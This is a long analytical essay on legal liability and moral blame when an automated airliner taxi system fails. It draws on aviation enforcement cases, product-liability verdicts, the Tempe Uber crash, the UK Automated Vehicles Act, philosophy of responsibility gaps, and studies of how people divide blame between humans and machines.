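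The EU's air operations rules are the most specific about taxiing. They make the pilot in command, whom they call the commander, responsible for the operation and safety of an aeroplane from when it is first ready to taxi until it comes to rest at the end of the flight and the engines are off. Airlines must also ensure that the person at the controls during taxiing is a qualified pilot or someone they have trained and designated to taxi. This requirement rules out taxiing with nobody at the controls, but it probably allows an automated system with two pilots watching.

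None of these rules makes an exception for automation, so the captain would stay in command while Boeing's system taxied. But the rules don't specify a penalty for a captain whose aircraft is harmed. A captain could be in command when a hidden software fault causes a collision and face no further legal consequences.

### Licence action when the autopilot is flying

In October 2009 the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew past Minneapolis on autopilot while discussing a new work schedule and using their laptops. They were out of contact with controllers for 91 minutes and did not know they had overshot until a flight attendant called them, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). The FAA revoked their licences, telling them in a letter that they had been "on a frolic of your own" (Star Tribune, *FAA revokes wayward Northwest pilots' licenses*, 2009). The pilots later agreed not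 to fight the revocations in return for permission to apply for new licences in August 2010 (MPR News, *FAA makes a deal with NWA Flight 188 pilots*, 2010).

The autopilot had not failed and the aircraft landed safely, so the case shows that pilots can lose their licences purely for failing to monitor. These pilots had stopped monitoring for an hour and a half, so the case is a poor guide to how the FAA would treat a pilot who looked away for ten seconds on a taxiway.

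Automated taxiing raises the question of when a captain may rely on somebody else. NTSB (1994) concerns an appeal to the board by Edward Morrison, an Eastern Airlines captain. In 1990, he was descending towards Atlanta and controllers had cleared the flight to 12,000 feet. The first officer read this back correctly but set 10,000 feet in the altitude selector. Morrison was studying charts for a new runway and had not heard the clearance. The aircraft was 1,400 feet too low when controllers noticed.

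Morrison argued that he had reasonably relied on the first officer. The board allows this defence only if three conditions hold:

- the task was somebody else's responsibility;
- the captain had no independent duty or ability to check the information;
- the captain had no reason to question the other person's performance.

Morrison failed because he knew that 10,000 feet was an unusual altitude for an arrival, and he could have asked the controller.

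The defence also failed in *Wayne C. Nutsch v. National Transportation Safety Board* (D.C. Circuit, 1995). The flying pilot had set an altitude alerter incorrectly, but standard practice assigned that task to the other pilot, the captain. The court upheld a 30-day suspension of the captain's licence. It contrasted the case with one from 1968, in which the board exonerated a captain who had relied on his co-pilot's account of a clearance, because industry practice made the co-pilot responsible for the radio.

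These cases all concern reliance on other crew members, so it is unclear whether a captain could use this defence for reliance on a machine. If the board extended it, the second condition would be hard to meet with Boeing's design, because the crew has a duty to oversee the system. A captain who missed a hold-short line could have seen it by looking out of the window. The defence might work better if a wingtip hit a parked aircraft, because the pilots may be unable to see the wingtip and have no other way to check the distance.

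The law could be harsher on a pilot who misheard a clearance. A Northwest captain, Merrell, took a clearance meant for American Flight 94 as his own. He read it back, but the American crew spoke at the same time and blocked his transmission, so the controller could not correct him. He climbed 1,200 feet above his assigned altitude and came too close to another airliner. The NTSB dismissed the FAA's case against him, but in 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals sided with the FAA, because the law then required the NTSB to defer to the FAA's reading of its own rules. Congress removed that requirement in 2012.

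If Boeing's system misheard a clearance, as Merrell did, the captain would have a better argument than Merrell had, because the software would have made the error. But the crew also listens to the radio, and the FAA could argue that at least one pilot should have caught the error.

A violation does not always lead to a penalty. The NTSB upheld the finding against Morrison, but the FAA waived the sanction under a programme that encourages pilots to report their mistakes. To qualify for the waiver, according to the law firm Shackelford, the violation must be inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The pilot must also file the report promptly, normally within ten days. Since 2015 the FAA has also preferred to handle honest mistakes through counselling and retraining.

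### Who pays the victims

Pilots seldom pay damages, even when a court finds that they were careless. In 1947 an American army fighter flying under "robot control" at 220 miles per hour hit a small Aeronca plane over Ohio and killed both people aboard. The army pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds, but the judge in *Brouse v. United States* (N.D. Ohio, 1949) found that he had not kept a proper lookout. The judge wrote that the duty to keep one under robot control "is unavoidable". The United States, as the pilot's employer, paid almost $20,000.

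This opinion is an early and clear statement that an autopilot does not relieve the pilot of the duty to look outside. At that speed the fighter covered about 1.5 kilometres between looks, so the finding is not surprising. However, the opinion is short and does not discuss whether the pilot could have seen the other aircraft in time, which would be a central question in an accident where the crew had two seconds to brake.

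Airlines likewise pay for their pilots' negligence. On international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for up to about 152,000 special drawing rights (roughly $200,000) for a passenger's death or injury in an accident, even if the airline did nothing wrong. Above that limit, the airline can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame. Passengers therefore don't have to show whether the captain or the software made the mistake.

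The airline can then try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer. In December 1995 the crew of American Airlines Flight 965 entered the wrong code for a radio beacon near Cali, Colombia. The aircraft turned towards the wrong beacon and hit a mountain, killing 159 people. American and its insurers paid victims and their families $300 million, then sought a contribution from Honeywell, which had made the flight computer, and Jeppesen, which had supplied its navigation data. The jury found American 75% responsible, Jeppesen 17% and Honeywell 8%, according to CBS News' *Jury*.

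This case is probably the closest aviation precedent for automated taxiing. A crew gave an automated system a bad instruction, the system followed it, and the crew noticed too late. The jury assigned most of the fault to the people flying but still held the suppliers partly responsible for a product that made the error easier to make. In an accident involving an automated taxi system, the airline would probably bear more of the fault if the system did exactly what the crew had asked, and less if it failed to follow a correct clearance.

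Victims can also sue the manufacturer if its product was defective. In May 2026 a federal jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of one passenger killed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the second of the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents (Yamat (2026)). Boeing had already accepted liability for the crash, so the jury decided only the amount. In the EU, a new directive explicitly treats software as a product, which makes it easier to claim compensation for defective code. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

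### When prosecutors charge the company

On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the loss of Flight 447. ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because it was not certain that their mistakes had caused the crash.

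Both companies blamed the pilots, who had climbed until the aircraft stalled. The presiding judge answered that the lower court had ignored the chain of events in which the pilots acted. The families' lawyers had argued that the companies knew about the problem with the airspeed probes and that the pilots had no training for such a failure at high altitude.

The ruling shows that a court can accept that pilots made fatal errors and still put all the criminal responsibility on the companies that left them unprepared. But the pilots died in the crash, so the court never had to decide whether to convict them too. The ruling may also change, since both companies plan to appeal to France's highest court, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

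### The safety driver in Tempe

No airline uses an automated taxi system, and no court appears to have decided a case about an accident with one. The closest decided cases about people who were supposed to monitor automation on the ground involve road vehicles.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if necessary.

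According to Smart Cities Dive, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and could not predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking, to reduce false alarms, so it sounded a warning and began to slow the car with about 0.2 seconds left. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

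Vasquez looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. Investigators concluded that she had been watching a video on her phone. Her lawyers said the video was only playing in the background while she checked work messages.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about operators' complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan (Fortune, 2019).

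The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez were very different, and Vasquez was the only person convicted. Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family, according to Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

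Vasquez pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed her inattention against Uber's decisions. The case shows that prosecutors can charge the monitor even when investigators also fault the company, but not how a court would divide the blame. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg, roughly as long as an average aircraft taxi. Airline pilots would usually have a better defence than she did, since they work in pairs and running checklists is part of their job.

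### Benavides v. Tesla

The leading civil case concerns a driver who had bought the automated system he was using. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at more than 60 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

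McGee settled with the victims separately. The victims then argued that Tesla's car was defective, chiefly because it let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system wasn't designed for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

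According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury put the losses of Benavides's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million. Tesla's share of the losses, one third, is about $42.6 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

The division of fault would matter more if the driver were suing. Marquette Law School points out that in most American states, a driver who was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla. A captain hurt in an automated taxi accident who sued the manufacturer could lose in the same way, while a passenger with identical injuries would recover in full from someone.

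Tesla has appealed. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*, business groups argued in July 2026 that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argued that if a company adds one safety feature, juries should not punish it for leaving out others. A feature that brakes for hazards outside the lane, for example, could cause false stops and rear-end collisions.

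The trial judge had already refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). In September, the victims' side told the appeal court that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The court does not seem to have ruled yet.

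If the verdict survives, a manufacturer of taxi systems could be held liable even if the pilot was careless. The argument that Tesla misled its customers would be weaker in aviation, because airlines train their pilots on a system's limits. The two design arguments would apply better. A victim could argue that the manufacturer should not have let crews use the system at an airport whose markings it could not read reliably, or that the cockpit should have had a way to check that a pilot was looking outside.

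### If the system crosses a hold-short line

Suppose an automated system is taxiing an airliner out for departure at an American airport. The aircraft's clearance is to hold short of runway 33. Both pilots are looking down at the before-take-off checklist when the system fails to brake. The aircraft crosses the hold-short line at 10 knots, and the captain stops it just before the edge of the runway. The controller tells an arriving aircraft to break off its landing, and nobody is hurt.

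The captain was in command throughout and so had a duty to prevent this. The FAA could allege that the crew deviated from its clearance and entered the runway area without permission. It could add a charge of careless operation if it thought one pilot should have been looking outside. The captain could reply that the crew had only 1.7 seconds to intervene, too short a time for most pilots to stop the aircraft even if they had been watching. A crew that saw the line coming and had a display showing no planned stop there would have a weaker excuse.

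American rules forbid airline crews to do anything during taxiing that safe operation does not require, but they allow required checklists, so running the checklist would not in itself count against the pilots. Their responsibility depends on whether the airline's procedures let both of them look down at the same time. If the pilots report the event promptly and have no recent violations, they have a good chance of avoiding a suspension, and retraining is the most likely outcome.

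Nobody would owe damages for injuries, and a criminal case would be very unlikely. The FAA would still examine the airline's procedures and the system's design. It could ground the system if the failure seemed likely to recur.

If the aircraft had instead rolled onto the runway and hit the landing aircraft, the airline would pay its passengers and probably sue the manufacturer for a share. People on the other aircraft could sue both companies. Whether a prosecutor charged anyone would depend heavily on the country and the crew's behaviour.

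A few facts could change these answers considerably:

| Changed fact | Pilots' licences | Damages after a collision | Prosecution after a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning sounded ten seconds before the line, and the crew ignored it | Suspension much more likely | Larger share for the airline | Possible for the pilots |
| The only warning came too late to stop | Weak case against the pilots | Larger share for the manufacturer | Unlikely for the pilots |
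| A pilot was watching a video | Suspension or revocation | Larger share for the airline | Most likely for that pilot, as in Tempe |
| The airline's procedure told both pilots to do the checklist there | Weaker case against the pilots | Larger share for the airline | More likely for the airline than for the pilots, where the law allows it |
| The aircraft's records listed the system as inoperative, and the crew used it anyway | Strong case against the captain | Larger share for the airline | Possible for the pilots |
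| The manufacturer knew that the system missed some lines and told nobody | Weak case against the pilots | Mostly the manufacturer, perhaps with punitive damages | Possible for the manufacturer |

These are predictions rather than settled law, but most have some support in decided cases. In a case involving a known defect, the NTSB upheld violations against James Shorter, captain of an Evergreen Boeing 747, after he used an autopilot listed as inoperative (*Opinion and Order*). A pilot who knows about a defect has a reason to question the system, so the reliance defence would also fail.

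When only the manufacturer knows about a fault, the same reasoning helps the pilots. They could not have guarded against the fault unless the system showed some sign of it on the day.

A misheard clearance would be harder to classify. If the system registered a clearance to cross that the controller had given to another aircraft, the taxiing would look normal. The FAA would ask whether the pilots heard the original call and whether they confirmed the clearance. If the design let the system accept a change without their confirmation, as Boeing's may, the captain could argue that the manufacturer had removed the crew's best chance to catch the error.

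### The British alternative

Britain has a different rule for cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat while an authorised system is driving is called the "user-in-charge" and generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light by itself, the user-in-charge commits no offence. A company, usually the manufacturer, is responsible to the regulator for the car's behaviour and can be fined or lose its authorisation.

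Despite this immunity, the user-in-charge is still responsible for matters such as insurance and the condition of the car. The system may signal the user to take over, and must allow enough time to do so. The immunity ends when that time runs out, even if the user has not touched the controls. Under an earlier act, the insurer must pay injured victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

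The government planned to bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so British courts have not yet ruled on the immunity. The act's most important feature for aviation is that the government can authorise a car only if it can drive safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or the road "with a view to immediate intervention".

Boeing's design would fail that test because it requires pilots to monitor the system and intervene. The driver of a car that worked the same way would have the same liability as any other driver. The British act shows that a legislature can remove the duty to monitor and the criminal liability together once a system is safe enough without a monitor, but it does not show that pilots should have immunity under Boeing's arrangement.

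A national law alone could not do the same for airliners, because Annex 2 makes the pilot in command responsible whether or not they are at the controls. A country could keep the captain in command but choose not to punish them for an approved system's errors. But its regulator would first have to approve a system to taxi without supervision, and Boeing has not proposed one.

### What pilots and controllers say

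Pilots' associations mostly want to keep authority with the crew. The European Cockpit Association believes humans should be the only decision-makers, which implies that pilots would remain responsible for those decisions. In 2023 it joined the American and international pilots' associations, ALPA and IFALPA, in a campaign to keep at least two pilots on every airline flight deck. None of the three seems to have published a position on who should be liable when an automated taxi system fails.

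Controllers have addressed automated manoeuvres more directly, though for emergencies rather than taxiing. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems*, a paper for the April 2026 conference of IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, covers systems that take over when pilots cannot respond. One example is Garmin's Autoland, which can choose an airport and land there by itself. European research projects on such systems had asked who would be responsible for separating the aircraft from other traffic, but their advisory boards had not reached a definite answer.

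The paper argues that once such a system has taken over, responsibility for the aircraft's path moves to the aircraft along with the decisions. Controllers would keep other traffic out of the way. The paper adds that they should not be accountable for a loss of separation if manufacturers' systems all behave differently and nobody has trained controllers to expect the differences. The federation's draft policy is narrower, calling for standard behaviour, procedures and training but with no rule on liability.

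This reasoning applies only partly to Boeing's system, which assumes that two pilots are fit and watching. But a ground controller would have the same practical problem if taxi systems from different manufacturers responded differently to a changed clearance. The managers of one of the European projects had not considered whether the aircraft should repeat a message when a controller says "say again". Boeing's system is supposed to ask the controller for clarification, so it would also need to handle such requests from the controller.

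When a collision avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend, the pilot must normally follow it, even if the controller has said otherwise. Under ICAO's procedures, the controller is then no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others that the manoeuvre directly affects. The controller becomes responsible again once the aircraft is back on its clearance or the crew has acknowledged a new one. A similar rule for automated taxiing could specify who is responsible when the system brakes on its own, and when that responsibility returns to the crew.

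## When it is fair to hold a monitoring pilot responsible

A captain legally remains in command while software steers the aircraft, but that does not settle whether the captain deserves blame when the software fails. The argument for blaming the captain relies on the fifth premise, that whoever has control is responsible. This premise is incomplete as a claim about blame, because philosophers have traditionally required knowledge as well as control. To deserve blame, a person must have been able to act differently, and must have known the relevant facts or been at fault for not knowing them.

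A crew can have full control of the aircraft without knowing that they need to intervene. Suppose another aircraft's transmission drowns out part of a controller's call, and the taxi system registers a clearance to cross a runway that the controller never gave. The brakes work and the pilots have a minute to use them, but they know of no reason to stop. Not knowing would be a poor excuse, though, if they noticed that the call was garbled and did not ask the controller to repeat it.

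Both conditions concern blame for an outcome. "Responsible" can also mean having accepted a duty, such as keeping watch, or having to explain what happened honestly to investigators and to the people it harmed. A captain who watches the taxiway carefully and still cannot stop in time has kept the duty to watch and deserves no blame, but should still give an account. If the captain watches a film while the system taxis faultlessly to the gate, there is no harm to be blamed for, but the captain has still broken the duty to keep watch. EASA's document makes pilots responsible for safe operation without separating these meanings.

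### Matthias's responsibility gap

Sometimes nobody seems to meet the conditions for blame. Matthias (2004) called this a "responsibility gap". He wrote that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible as long as it behaves as the manufacturer specified, because the manual lets the operator predict what it will do. If it behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. Some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, we don't blame the technician, and society bears the loss.

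Matthias argued that the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for machines that learn while in use. Their behaviour depends on what they have been exposed to since leaving the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it well enough to be fairly blamed for it. He also thought that society could not give up such machines and would therefore have to face this gap in responsibility.

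This argument applies only partly to automated taxiing. EASA has said that it would not, at first, let safety-related systems keep learning in service, so the network on the aircraft would be the one the manufacturer tested. If the testing was careless, the manufacturer is to blame and there is no gap. But Matthias also pointed out that engineers cannot read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from test inputs. It took thousands of simulated runs to discover that the TaxiNet prototype steered badly when the aircraft's own shadow was in the camera's view. A manufacturer that tested diligently and still missed a failure like this would have a reasonable excuse.

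His remarks about supervision apply more directly to the crew. Like Bainbridge, he thought a person cannot supervise a machine that has better information or acts too fast, as a taxi system sometimes will.

In Matthias's account, the manual transfers responsibility to the operator because it gives the operator control. A manufacturer therefore could not close the gap just by writing that the pilot must monitor the system at all times and correct its errors. That instruction would make every failure seem part of normal operation, and so the pilot's responsibility, but it would not help the pilot predict when errors will occur.

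### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to prevent such gaps through design. They wrote mainly about weapons but extended their theory to cars. In their view, putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information to decide well or may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

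Tracking requires a system to respond to the facts around it and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. One safe taxi does not prove that a system meets this requirement. We also have to ask whether the aircraft would have held if the controller had told it to, and whether it would have stopped if there had been a baggage cart around the corner. The two philosophers describe a program that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. TaxiNet's sensitivity to the aircraft's shadow was a similar weakness.

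Boeing's design is meant to track the right things by following the controller's clearance, stopping for obstacles and obeying the crew when they intervene. The Caravan tests were too simplified to show how well it does this. An airport could also make the condition easier to meet by allowing automated taxiing only on routes that cross no runways or service roads, which would be equivalent to the separate lanes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest for automated cars.

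The reasons that a system tracks can belong to designers or legislators as well as the pilot. An automatic brake that stops the aircraft against the captain's wishes could therefore still be under meaningful human control. This makes the theory broader than the idea of a meaningful override, which concerns only the crew. The theory also leaves open the moral question of which reasons should take priority. A system that squeezes past a parked aircraft to save two minutes is responding to a human reason, the airline's wish to be punctual, but the safety of the people beside the wing should count for more.

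Tracing starts from the idea that we blame a drunk driver for choosing to drink before driving, even if the driver could not avoid the crash when it happened. For automated systems, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that at least one person involved in the design or use understands both what the system can do and that others may justifiably hold them to account for its effects.

An automated taxi system could easily fail this condition. An engineer may know that low sun confuses the cameras but assume that dealing with it is the crew's job. The captain accepts that job but doesn't know that low sun is a problem. Even if both are conscientious, neither has all of the required understanding. The airline could close this gap by teaching pilots the system's known weaknesses, or the manufacturer could make a named engineer answerable for them. European airlines already have to appoint an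 accountable manager, but that person would also need to understand the system.

The theory also helps to determine what a pilot should check in advance. Van den Hoven argued that pilots must find out, or have others find out, whether their equipment will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked and didn't can be held responsible for a later failure that results. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who become responsible instead if they did their work badly. It would therefore be fair to blame a captain for skipping a required test of the disconnect button, but not for failing to discover that the network misreads worn paint.

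### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame the pilot and look no further, even when they should. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator, as the nearest human, takes the blame despite having had limited control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept running, and newspapers blamed human error in their headlines. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Plant managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

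Her other main example is Air France 447. She observes that certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. When an accident arises from how the pilot and the automation interact, no equipment has failed by that standard, so the pilot appears to be the only part that malfunctioned. A safety assessment of a taxi system could have the same effect. If the analyst has assumed that crews will catch every failure of a certain kind, an accident in which a crew misses one will look as if the pilots departed from the design.

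Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) applies the idea to airline pilots in general, calling them "largely totemic humans" whose main role becomes taking the blame. This goes too far, because pilots handle many malfunctions well and seldom pay damages after an accident.

Elish is more careful. She accepts that automation has made flying much safer, and she writes about public perceptions rather than legal liability. She also describes a case in which no crumple zone formed, meaning that the human operators did not take the blame for the machine's failure. In the 1980s, a software error in a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not tell from the machine that anything was wrong, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, months of inquiries had already implicated the manufacturer. The French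 appeal court's conviction of Airbus and Air France in 2026 also suggests that blame can move away from the human operators, although it came 17 years after the crash.

So this pattern can occur but doesn't always, and a few famous accidents can't show how common it is. Being the nearest human also doesn't make a pilot innocent. To show that a pilot has become a crumple zone, somebody has to establish how much control the pilot really had.

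### The case for keeping the pilot responsible

Unlike a bystander to a machine's failure, a captain has accepted command knowing that it includes responsibility for problems other people cause. Captains train for years to take on this responsibility and earn more because of it. Navies have long held a ship's captain accountable for a grounding that happens while the captain is asleep, and most captains accept this as part of the job.

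Under Boeing's design, the crew also chooses whether to engage the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it. Likewise, when a captain hands taxiing over to software, the software's decisions become part of how the captain operates the aircraft.

There is also a practical argument for holding one person responsible. If the captain, the first officer, the airline, the manufacturer and the airport all share responsibility, each may assume that another has made an important check. One person who knows they will have to answer for the taxi has a reason to refuse it if they have doubts. This argument does not depend on how quickly anyone can react, because most of the benefit of assigning responsibility this way comes before the aircraft moves.

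Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that the lives saved could justify a duty to monitor. If automated cars reduced accidents by 15%, and a duty to watch the road and intervene lowered deaths by another 15%, the person in the car would seem to have a moral obligation to watch. The same reasoning applies to pilots, who are already on the flight deck and know more about taxiing than anyone else on board.

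### What acceptance cannot do

These arguments support giving the pilot duties, but they give weaker support for blaming the pilot, because agreeing to a task does not make someone able to do it. Suppose a lifeguard agrees to watch a beach that is too long for one person. We could criticise the lifeguard for taking the job without objecting, but not for failing to reach a swimmer in trouble two kilometres away. Similarly, promising to correct every error of a taxi system does not make a captain react any faster.

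Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think a duty to intervene is legitimate only if people have a real chance of fulfilling it. They consider it a form of defamation to publicly blame somebody for a death they could not have prevented, and worse when the state does it, because people trust its verdicts. In 2014 they doubted that car users could stay alert for accidents this rare, since German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, but they left the question to future evidence. The experiments with airline pilots suggest that their doubts were reasonable, although two trained pilots should do better than one car user.

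The argument from choice is also weaker if the choice is not free. Airlines might require automated taxiing to save fuel, or schedule flights on the assumption that crews will use it. A captain could still refuse in thick fog, and would be partly to blame for not refusing. But on an ordinary day, a captain who followed the airline's policy would have had little choice, and the airline would be responsible for the policy. The choice must also be informed. Unlike someone tossing a coin, who knows the odds, a captain may not know how often the system fails or in what lighting conditions.

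Making the captain alone answerable for the taxi may move the problem rather than solve it, because engineers and managers who know the captain will answer for it have less reason to check their own work. It would be better to make each party answer for what it can control. The captain would answer for the decision to engage the system and for keeping watch, the airline for its procedures and training, and the manufacturer for what the software detects and does. The captain could still keep final authority over the aircraft throughout.

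Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider dropping the duty to intervene and making users pay for accidents without blaming them. Everyone who uses an automated vehicle imposes a similar risk on others, so all users could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. They reject putting the whole burden on the user whose vehicle crashes, because that user has only had worse luck than the others. Airline insurance already works somewhat like their preferred scheme. It pays the victims but does not establish why the accident happened, so somebody would still have to answer for that.

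### Whether responsibility gaps matter

Some philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that holding responsible includes several practices, such as demanding explanations and correcting behaviour, which remain possible when a machine is involved. Sven Nyholm proposed in 2018 seeing automated systems as working under human supervision, in a collaboration where the humans set the goals and can stop the machine. This describes Boeing's design quite well. The crew chooses the destination, the manufacturer decides how the system behaves, and both can be responsible. But showing that somebody is responsible does not show that the pilot is. In a failure that leaves the crew no time, Nyholm's approach would look to the people who designed and approved the system.

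Others accept that responsibility gaps may exist but don't think they matter much. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, writing about military robots in 2016, argued that the crucial question is whether a technology redistributes risk fairly. By this standard, regulators could approve a taxi system that fails dangerously once in ten million hours. If it then failed, there might be nobody to blame, but approving it could still have been right. John Danaher went further in 2022 and welcomed some gaps, because machines could spare people from making tragic choices. His argument has little bearing on taxiing, which seldom involves such choices.

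Simpson and Müller's question is useful for automated taxiing. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think that automated vehicles can be in everyone's interest if they reduce everyone's risk, even though they will kill some people who would otherwise have lived. But they see a major ethical problem if an identifiable group faces a higher risk than before. At an airport, fewer deaths overall would not be enough to justify a system that made passengers safer but baggage cart drivers less safe because it was worse than a pilot at spotting small vehicles.

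It therefore seems acceptable to blame nobody for some accidents, as long as nobody can use this to avoid the other two kinds of responsibility. The manufacturer still has to explain and correct the failure, and victims should not have to prove that a particular person was culpable to receive compensation. However, people who hear about an accident may insist on blaming someone.

### How people divide blame

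*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies that tested this. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, was in charge, and another was supposed to monitor and intervene. Participants then rated, on 100-point scales, how much each driver was to blame and, in most of the studies, how much each had caused the death.

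When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the main driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it, they blamed the human more than the machine. The machine's rating also depended on its partner. A machine that drove badly was rated 57.2 when its monitor was human and 68 when its monitor was another machine. In a separate study, it was rated 59.5 with a human monitor and 75.6 when it drove alone.

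The size of the difference varied widely. With both at fault, the human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The difference was 10.7 points in the fourth study, which used realistic newspaper articles, and fell to 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The tendency to blame the human more is therefore fairly well established for cars, but it may be small in the general population. In other experiments, however, Franklin and colleagues found more blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues note in a November 2026 paper.

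Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people consider the driver's ability when assigning blame. Each of their 250 participants read one of five stories in which an automated car suddenly asked its driver to take over, the driver failed to, and the car crashed. The driver had been attentive in one story and distracted in the other four, for a short or a long time, by either using the entertainment system or mind-wandering.

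Participants understood that distraction left the driver less able to intervene, but this made no significant difference to how responsible they held the driver. They rated the car about 65 points and its manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than the driver. They put about as much blame on drivers whose minds had wandered as on those who had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news. With only 50 people per story, the study could have missed small effects. The car always signalled for help, so the study does not show how people would judge the driver if the car failed without warning.

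Beckers and colleagues also cite studies in which people shifted blame to the vehicle or its manufacturer when the driver could not override the vehicle. Installing an override may therefore lead people to blame the pilot even when a failure leaves no time to use it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this tendency extends beyond driving, with some limits. In four studies, about 1,800 people in total read about mistakes by a two-member team at a bank, with no indication of which member was at fault. Participants gave a human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, even when they had to imagine themselves as that human. The results suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, and so see the human as responsible for the decision.

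But people sometimes blame the machine more than the human. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), one party told another to make money, and the second decided independently to hack banks. Participants blamed the hacker more, whether it was the human or the AI. If a crew only selected a gate and the taxi system chose a dangerous route to it, people might likewise put most of the blame on the system.

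The rules of a trial may also shift blame towards people. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases about generative AI, such as a kidnapping scam with a cloned voice. At first, 36% of them assigned some of the fault to the AI. The experimenters then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of its share went to its user or the victim instead of the company that deployed it. The range is too wide to predict a verdict, but a jury that could not blame a taxi system might similarly shift some of the system's share to the pilots.

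None of these participants judged an airline crew. They might expect more of a professional pilot than of a car owner, or trust a pilot's account more. Surveys of whom people blame also can't establish who deserves blame. Still, the results give investigators a reason to state clearly how much time a crew had, since readers may not allow for it on their own. Even that might not be enough, because Beckers's participants recognised the driver's reduced ability and blamed the driver anyway.

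### One accident, three variants

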